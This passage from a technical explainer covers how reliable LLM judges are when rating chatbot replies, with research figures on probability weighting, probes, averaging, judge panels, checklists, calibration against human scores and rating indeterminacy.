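Nearly all the gain came from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's written scores tied on 17% of pairs and Llama's on 35%. On those pairs, the mean was right about 70% of the time. Where the written scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

A bank that has the probabilities has little reason to ask for a number out of 100. When Wang and colleagues let the judges use 99 levels instead of 9, GPT-4o's written scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and Llama's still tied on 24%. The extra levels didn't improve the accuracy of the mean either, which fell from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama.

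The bank can also compare two replies without assuming that the labels are evenly spaced. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are labels drawn independently for the two replies, it can calculate

$$P(X_1 > X_2) - P(X_1 < X_2),$$

which depends only on the order of the labels. For the two "good" replies above, this is 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30 in favour of the first. On RewardBench, this method was almost as accurate as the mean, at 87.8% for GPT-4o.

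### What reasoning does to the probabilities

Written reasoning makes the mean less useful because it concentrates the probability on one rating. On a 0–100 scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution averaged 10.3 points without reasoning and 3.9 with it. Averaged over the four judges, removing the reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench by 6.5 percentage points for the mean but only 1.4 for the mode.

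In the earlier example, where the reason opens with either a fault or praise, the weighted score is 3.02 after the fault and 3.97 after the praise. To recover the overall mean of 3.4, the bank would have to average the scores from several calls with different reasons, which takes far more computation than reading one set of probabilities.

Leaving out the reasoning isn't always better. Small judges, which are also old, often needed it when picking the better of two responses without scoring them. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2 7B's accuracy on this task, using the mean, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without reasoning.

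Many hosted models don't return token probabilities, which is a bigger obstacle. A bank that uses one of these needs a different method or an open model. With an open model, it could also train the judge's rating probabilities. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* describes how to train them to match the distribution of human ratings rather than a single correct score.

### Reading the model's internal state

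As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which can contain information about a reply's quality that the written rating leaves out. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, which found that judges often changed their written ratings between calls, tested this as a remedy. The judge reads the prompt and the response, and software copies the activations $z$ from one layer at the point where the rating would begin. A small trained formula, called a probe, turns them into a score. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

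$$\text{score} = w \cdot z + b.$$

The probe learns its weights from pairs of better and worse responses. The researchers trained some probes on pairs that GPT-4 had helped label. For others, they skipped labelling and treated responses from stronger models as better than those from weaker ones.

They compared probes with probability-weighted scores and with a simpler method, in which they asked the judge whether a response is good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The table shows how often each method scored the better response higher, averaged over ten benchmarks. They broke ties between written scores at random. Selene-1, like Prometheus, is a model trained specifically for judging.

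| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Probability-weighted | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | failed | failed | 73% |

Probability weighting worked well for three judges but badly for Qwen3 14B, and Prometheus didn't follow the prompt. The paper attributes Qwen's result to poorly calibrated probabilities. Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time, which may be a simpler explanation. A 10 begins with the token "1", so the probability of "1" would combine the probabilities of the best and worst scores. A scale that stops at 9, or labels that begin with different tokens, would avoid this problem.

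Probes improved the results for both of these judges, but they did not help in every case. With Phi-4, accuracy rose from 59% to 88% on JudgeBench but fell from 83% to 76% on RewardBench. Probes were also better at ordering responses than at rating them. Phi-4's written and probability-weighted scores both had a correlation of 0.59 with reference ratings, compared with only 0.46 to 0.47 for the probes. The training may push probe scores towards the extremes. The probability of "yes" has a similar fault, since it is usually close to 0 or 1.

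A probe needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most hosted models. Results also varied considerably between training runs. A trained probe gives the same score for the same activations, but rewording the prompt changes the activations, so neither a probe nor a weighted score removes the variation caused by wording.

### Averaging repeated calls

Any bank can average, even if it sees only the judge's written answers. If repeated ratings of a reply have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and their noise is independent, the average of $n$ ratings has a standard deviation of

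$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If a judge's scores for the same reply have a standard deviation of 5 points, averaging four calls reduces it to 2.5, and averaging 25 reduces it to 1. Halving the noise always takes four times as many calls. If the judge rates every reply 8 points too high, the average will also be 8 points too high, however many calls the bank makes.

Averaging labels can also give a finer score, since three "good" ratings and two "excellent" ones average 3.4. But this works only where the label varies. In the earlier model, with noise of 5 points and labels 25 points wide, two replies with true impressions of 60 and 65 would both almost always be rated "good". Even after infinitely many calls, their average scores would differ by only 1.1 points instead of 5. Probability weighting has the same limit, because it calculates the average that those calls would approach.

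Repeated calls do even less to correct mistakes. A judge's random noise is new on each call, but its misreading of a particular reply tends to recur. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between votes from the same model on LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction following. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between errors, $n$ votes carry as much information as

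$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$. Even an unlimited number of Qwen3 votes would therefore be worth less than 1.1 independent votes, and an unlimited number of MiniMax votes about 1.5.

The bank can reword the prompt for each call so that averaging the scores also reduces the effect of wording, without adding calls. Scale AI gave three judges slightly different prompts with the same meaning and combined their results, which cut the variance of its evaluations by at least half. Three independent judges would cut it by two thirds. The company reported this result itself, without sample sizes, and didn't compare it with three calls using the same prompt.

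A majority vote discards some information from the repeated calls, because a three-to-two split gives the same verdict as a unanimous vote. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes a calibration method that uses the full distribution of votes, which matters most when the right answer may be a tie.

### Averaging different judges

A panel of different models should make more varied mistakes than one model called repeatedly. It does, but by less than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so

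$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. A simulated panel with independent errors was right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

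The panel still beat the nine judges' average accuracy of 67.5%, and a bank without reference answers wouldn't know which judge was best. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. When all nine models give a defensible minority answer, the study counts nine errors.

Stronger judges aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench.

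| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation between errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from different companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's answers, which would count against all three judges at once. The mixed panel had the most effective votes but was less accurate than the three strong judges. Weak judges make different errors, but also more of them. The bank should therefore choose a panel by testing its accuracy on replies with known ratings, not by counting effective votes.

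Shared errors also matter when the bank tests whether one chatbot is better than another. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of replies, the bank has 1,000 votes but only 100 independent pairs. In one set of RewardBench comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a significant result in 79% of resampled panels when they treated every vote as independent, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. The bank should average the judges' votes on each pair and run the test on those averages.

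### Adding up yes-or-no answers

The bank can also replace one broad question about how helpful a reply is with many narrow yes-or-no questions. It could ask whether the reply states the fee, whether it gives the right phone number and whether it explains what the customer should do next. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

If a judge answers "yes" to each checklist question with a probability of 0.9, a single answer has a standard deviation of 30 points on a 0–100 scale. Averaging 20 independent answers reduces this to 6.7 points. But if the answers have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is 14.7 points, because the 20 answers reduce noise only as much as about four independent ones would. This could explain why a checklist did so badly in the test with travel plans.

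*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) developed a fuller version of this method. People first divide each quality into parts, such as grammar and readability for fluency, and write a question for each part. GPT-4o adds more varied and more detailed questions, then filters out those that overlap or don't fit the quality. The judge then answers the questions in groups. Rating a summary this way with GPT-4o cost about 1.4 cents at the time. People had to choose the parts because models sometimes confused one quality with another when doing it themselves.

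Twelve judge models agreed with one another much more when they used checklists than when they gave G-Eval's numeric ratings. On SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 with checklists and 0.09 with G-Eval. On Topical-Chat, it was 0.45 and 0.06. The gap is smaller when measured by Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Fleiss' kappa was 0.48 with checklists and 0.19 with G-Eval on SummEval, and 0.45 and 0.34 on Topical-Chat. The checklist figures appear to measure agreement on individual yes-or-no answers rather than on a final score. Each judge ran once at temperature zero, so the study doesn't show whether checklists reduce variance between repeated runs.

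Checklists also usually brought ratings closer to human ones. On SummEval, the average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.50 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.52 to 0.55 for Mistral-Large, the best judge. On Topical-Chat, it fell from 0.62 to 0.59 for Qwen2.5-72B. When three people applied the checklist to 20 summaries, their scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the original human ratings from 1 to 5, so the checklist measures something close to what the ordinary ratings measure, but not exactly the same thing.

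One weakness is that every question has the same weight by default, so a bank reply that gives the wrong fee could still score 19 out of 20. Some qualities also don't suit a yes-or-no answer, especially in long texts that are clear in one half and confusing in the other. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their tests covered only summaries and short dialogue replies.

Checklists that a model writes for each prompt may also be too short to give fine-grained scores. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) generated them for 754 inputs from LLMBar. Its standard method produced 1 to 19 questions per checklist, with an average of 4.6. A checklist with five questions allows only six different scores, two more than the bank's four labels.

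A small test in medical training suggests that what a question asks about matters at least as much as its format. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded students' interviews with patients using an exam checklist. Its intraclass correlation with human graders was 0.41 over 67 interviews, but 0.85 when the researchers excluded exam stations that involved other tasks, such as reading documents. In 1–5 ratings of 12 dialogues for naturalness, fluency and coherence, only the coherence ratings correlated significantly with human scores. But the human raters barely agreed with one another on these qualities, so a checklist might not have helped.

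## Is a stable rating also a correct one?

A judge that answers "good" to every reply is perfectly repeatable but uninformative. If $t$ is the correct rating of a reply and $X$ is the judge's rating, the average squared error over many calls has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-t)^2] = \text{Var}(X) + (\mathbb{E}[X]-t)^2.$$

The first part is the repeat variance, and the second depends on how far the judge's average rating is from the correct one. Suppose the bank's replies are evenly divided among the four labels, coded from 1 to 4. The judge that always answers "good" has no repeat variance, but its squared errors are 4, 1, 0 and 1, which average 1.5. A judge that picks the correct label on 70% of calls and a neighbouring label on the rest has an average squared error of 0.3, although two of its calls on the same reply agree less than 60% of the time.

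Averaging repeated calls shrinks only the first part, and measuring the second takes ratings from outside the judge.

### Steady scores in the wrong place

Sunkavalli had twelve LLM judges each mark the same Brazilian essays three times, and the judges differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below them, although the two models' marks correlated with the human marks almost equally well.

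Trained people differ much less in severity than the LLM judges. In a second dataset, two trained people marked each of 1,400 English essays, and their average marks were only about 1% of the scale apart. The judges' averages spanned 15–33% of the scale. A range across eleven judges will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, but the judges' standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large.

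More calls to each judge would have done little about this. On the Brazilian essays, differences between repeated calls made up 7.8% of the variance in scores, while differences in severity between judges made up 16.7% and disagreements about particular essays made up 14.3%. By the study's standard, most judges were steady enough with a single call, and the others needed two. Yet the best judge's typical error was smaller than the typical gap between the two human raters on only one of the four sets of English essays.

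### Calibrating on human-scored examples

A constant error is easy to correct. The bank can have people score a sample of replies, calculate how far the judge's average is from theirs, and adjust every later score by that amount. Sunkavalli tested this on essays not used for the calibration. The table gives the average error over the twelve judges, measured as a root mean square.

| Correction | Error, in points out of 1,000 |
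|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Constant offset from 10 essays | 167 |
| Constant offset from 30 essays | 162 |
| Constant offset from 100 essays | 160 |
| Offset and stretching of the scale, from 100 essays | 154 |

Ten essays achieved most of the gain, and going from 30 to 100 added little. The remaining error comes from disagreement about individual essays, which no constant can remove. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the total error was 243 points and the offset 189, which leaves

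$$\sqrt{243^2 - 189^2} \approx 153.$$

The same calculation for Llama 3.3 70B, which has an error of 183 and an offset of 30, leaves an error of 181. After correction, the harshest judge would therefore have the smallest error of the twelve and the most lenient judge would have the largest.

These errors are still large. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human mark would produce an error of about 180. The uncorrected judges did slightly worse than that, and the corrected ones did only about 11% better. The judges were much more useful for ranking essays, which a constant mark can't do. The human marks also came from practice-essay websites and contain errors, which make the judges' errors look larger.

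Calibration matters most to a bank that blocks replies below a fixed score. With a pass mark of 600 and the human marks taken as correct, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Calibrating on 100 essays cut that to 10%, but Nova Lite then wrongly passed another 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

A constant offset also works badly if severity depends on quality. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were more generous to weak essays than to strong ones, while on another they were more generous to strong essays. An offset also does not carry over to a different prompt. Asking for one overall score instead of five sub-scores made some judges harsher and others more lenient, by as much as 0.8 standard deviations of the human marks. A bank that switches from numbers to labels should therefore expect to recalibrate.

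Sub-scores that track one another too closely need a different remedy. When six of the cheaper judges scored each of the five qualities in a separate call, the correlation that remained between sub-scores after accounting for essay quality fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

### When the provider updates the model

A judge can lose its calibration if the model behind it changes. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

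| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and their direction varied even within one company's models. Repeat tests of a single version would not have revealed them, because each version's ratings were fairly steady. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its students' average would have fallen by 133 points with no change in their writing. All the judges ran on one cloud platform, so some of the shifts may be due to its software rather than the models.

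Agreement with human marks changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change only severity. A bank might therefore notice an update by tracking agreement, but tracking severity is more efficient. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five severity shifts at least 86% of the time, although the smallest shift needed about 100 essays.

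### Separating consistency from agreement with people

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tests consistency first and compares a judge with people only afterwards. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here it estimates the hidden quality $\theta_j$ of text $j$ from the ratings a judge gives under several versions of a prompt. With prompt version $p$, the chance of a rating of at least $k$ is

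$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}.$$

The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of reaching level $k$, and $\alpha_p$ sets how sharply ratings respond to quality. Suppose $\alpha = 2$ and the thresholds for "good" and "excellent" are 0 and 1.5. A reply with a quality of 1 has an 88% chance of at least "good" and a 27% chance of "excellent", so the judge labels it "good" 61% of the time. Each text has the same quality $\theta_j$ under every version of the prompt, so changes in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be attributed to the wording.

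The consistency stage needs no human ratings. The researchers added typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to each prompt and calculated two measures. The first, $C_V$, is low if the texts that share a rating are about equally similar in quality under every version of the prompt, and the paper accepts values below 0.1. The second is marginal reliability,

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_j)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_j^2]},$$

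where $\hat\theta_j$ is the estimated quality of a text and $\sigma_j^2$ the uncertainty of that estimate. The paper requires at least 0.7. A judge that always answered "good" would fail, because its ratings give no reason to estimate a different quality for any two texts. But a judge that consistently rewarded long replies could pass.

The second stage fits the same model to human ratings. It then compares the judge's results with the human ones on the gap in estimated quality between the best-rated and worst-rated texts, and on the overall distribution of quality. Neither measure checks individual texts. If a judge swapped its ratings of the best and worst replies, the distribution would stay the same, so the bank would also need to compare ratings reply by reply.

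The paper tested seven judges, all now fairly old, on texts and AI-generated images. For images, $\rho$ was 0.80 to 0.96, among the highest values in the study, yet the correlation with human scores was close to zero, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for texts. The paper concludes that the text judges measured roughly the same quality as people on a different scale, while the image judges may have measured something else. The image judges were also very sensitive to prompt wording, so they would have failed the first stage on $C_V$. Someone who looked only at $\rho$ would have trusted them.

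The researchers also varied the instructions and rating scale for judging chatbot replies in Topical-Chat. More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to small changes in wording. For GPT-4o's ratings of naturalness, $C_V$ fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking for reasoning as well lowered it to 0.01. But asking for reasoning made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five qualities tested.

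Changing the scale mainly affected $\rho$. For the three qualities originally rated from 1 to 3, $\rho$ ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 across the judges. It rose to 0.90–0.95 on a 1–5 scale, but a 1–7 scale gave no consistent further gain (0.81–0.97). Some of the improvement comes simply from having more levels, and it doesn't mean that the five-point ratings were closer to human ones.

### When more than one label is right

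Comparing an LLM judge's ratings with human ratings assumes that each reply has one correct label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that several labels are often reasonable because the criterion is vague or the text lacks context. If raters may choose only one, people and LLM judges can choose different labels even when they consider the same ones reasonable.

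Suppose the bank asks whether a reply is misleading. Of the people it asks, 20% think only "yes" is reasonable, 50% think only "no" is, and 30% could accept either. If those 30% have to choose and split evenly, 35% of all the answers will be "yes". Yet 50% of people would accept "yes" as a reasonable answer. Now compare two judges with these people:

| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Either | "Yes" when forced to choose | Accepts "yes" |
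|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Judge E | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge F | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

Judge E accepts the same answers as the people do, but always answers "yes" when either answer would do. Judge F never accepts both answers. Judge F matches the people's forced choices perfectly and judge E doesn't, so the bank would select judge F. But if the bank wants to hold back any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call misleading, judge E would correctly hold back this reply and judge F would let it through.

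More forced choices can't solve this, because 35% "yes" is compatible with both the people's views and judge F's. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover the underlying views only if every combination of reasonable answers has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, the bank can add "maybe" and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. In simulations, judges selected using one human rating per item with such an option were as good as those selected using three ratings per item without it. Four labels have 15 possible combinations, so it would be easier to let raters tick every label they find reasonable.

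Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with their own method. On one task, judging whether online comments were toxic, Mistral Small was the best judge, but it came second to last in the ranking based on forced choices, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first.

This example depends on an assumption about how many people who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it, because the dataset recorded only forced choices. In an early version of the analysis, Claude was the better judge if that share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was better if it was 30% or more. The bank would need to collect the extra answers to know which case applied.

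### Missing large differences in quality

Vague criteria can't explain every disagreement between LLM judges and people. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models take the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The official examiners marked the judgments the models wrote, and GPT-4o then marked them using criteria from the official documents and a correct legal analysis for reference.

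| Model that wrote the judgment | Examiners | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50 out of 100, so the examiners failed all three judgments and GPT-4o would have passed them. Calibration would correct only GPT-4o's overall leniency. Its marks averaged about 63 points above the examiners', and subtracting that leaves 25, 27 and 22. All three judgments would then correctly fail, but a 29-point difference in quality would still appear as a 3-point difference in marks.

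The examiners and GPT-4o disagreed most about whether the judgments applied the right law. The examiners gave each judgment 0 out of 30 for this, and GPT-4o gave each 28. GPT-4o's marks for language were within a point of the examiners' for two of the three. The examiners said that GPT-4.1's judgment looked convincing until they read it closely, so GPT-4o may have rewarded polished writing. The test covers only three texts and one old LLM judge, but it shows that such a judge's scores can be badly wrong even with a detailed rubric and a reference answer.

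GPT-4o did far better in the same study when the questions had definite answers. It extracted facts from descriptions of 101 cases, such as the filing date, the fee paid and whether a representative had filed the appeal. Its average accuracy was about 97%, and GPT-4.1's was about 98%. Some questions were easy. Only 4% of the appeals were late, so always answering "on time" would be right in 96% of cases. But dates and fees vary from case to case, and the models were nearly always right about those too.

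Judges also rate some less clear-cut qualities well, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff found with sentiment. They sometimes mark essays well too. On one set of English essays, the best judge's marks had a correlation of 0.69 with a trained person's marks, while that person's marks had a correlation of 0.62 with a second person's.

### Are steadier judges closer to people?

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) is the best recent test of how consistency relates to agreement. Five judges compared pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, in both orders, on 4,000 requests where a person had already voted for one response. Han and Kim repeated about 500 of the comparisons twice and used each judge's verdicts to rank the nine systems that had written the responses.

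| Judge | Same verdict all three times | Kappa with human votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81% | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The steadier judges generally agreed more with people, perhaps because random noise limits how closely a judge's ratings can match theirs. But the two steadiest judges were the only ones run at temperature zero, and GPT-6 Luna had its reasoning turned off, so the settings may explain part of the pattern. Five judges are also too few to establish a general rule.

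Flash-Lite gave the same verdict every time a comparison was repeated, but its agreement with the human votes was low, with a kappa of only 0.30. Some of the disagreement comes from how agreement was measured. Each comparison had a single human vote, which may not reflect what most people would prefer. The researchers had also excluded votes for a tie, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement.

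These errors largely averaged out when the two best judges compared whole systems. People had a clear preference in 23 pairs of systems, and Flash-Lite and Haiku each picked the same system as people did in 22 of them. In those 22 pairs, 25 verdicts were enough to identify the preferred system reliably, whereas eight of the 23 pairs needed 50 or more human votes. A judge can therefore be both cheaper and less noisy than individual human votes when comparing whole systems.

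Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, the other judges failed to reach the human conclusion reliably in some pairs: Sonnet in 6 of the 23, Opus in 8 and Luna in 16. Part of the reason is a consistent preference for certain systems. Human votes ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth. But the human votes measure popularity, and the larger models may have given more weight to correctness.

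Developers without human ratings often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim preregistered the prediction that this would make conclusions more accurate. On average it did, but only by filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna's ratings gave a clear conclusion for 14 pairs, and 7 of those conclusions were right. When Haiku's ratings also had to support the conclusion, 7 of the remaining 8 were right, but 15 of the 23 pairs had no conclusion. Combining Haiku with Flash-Lite did not help, because both gave the wrong result for the same pair.
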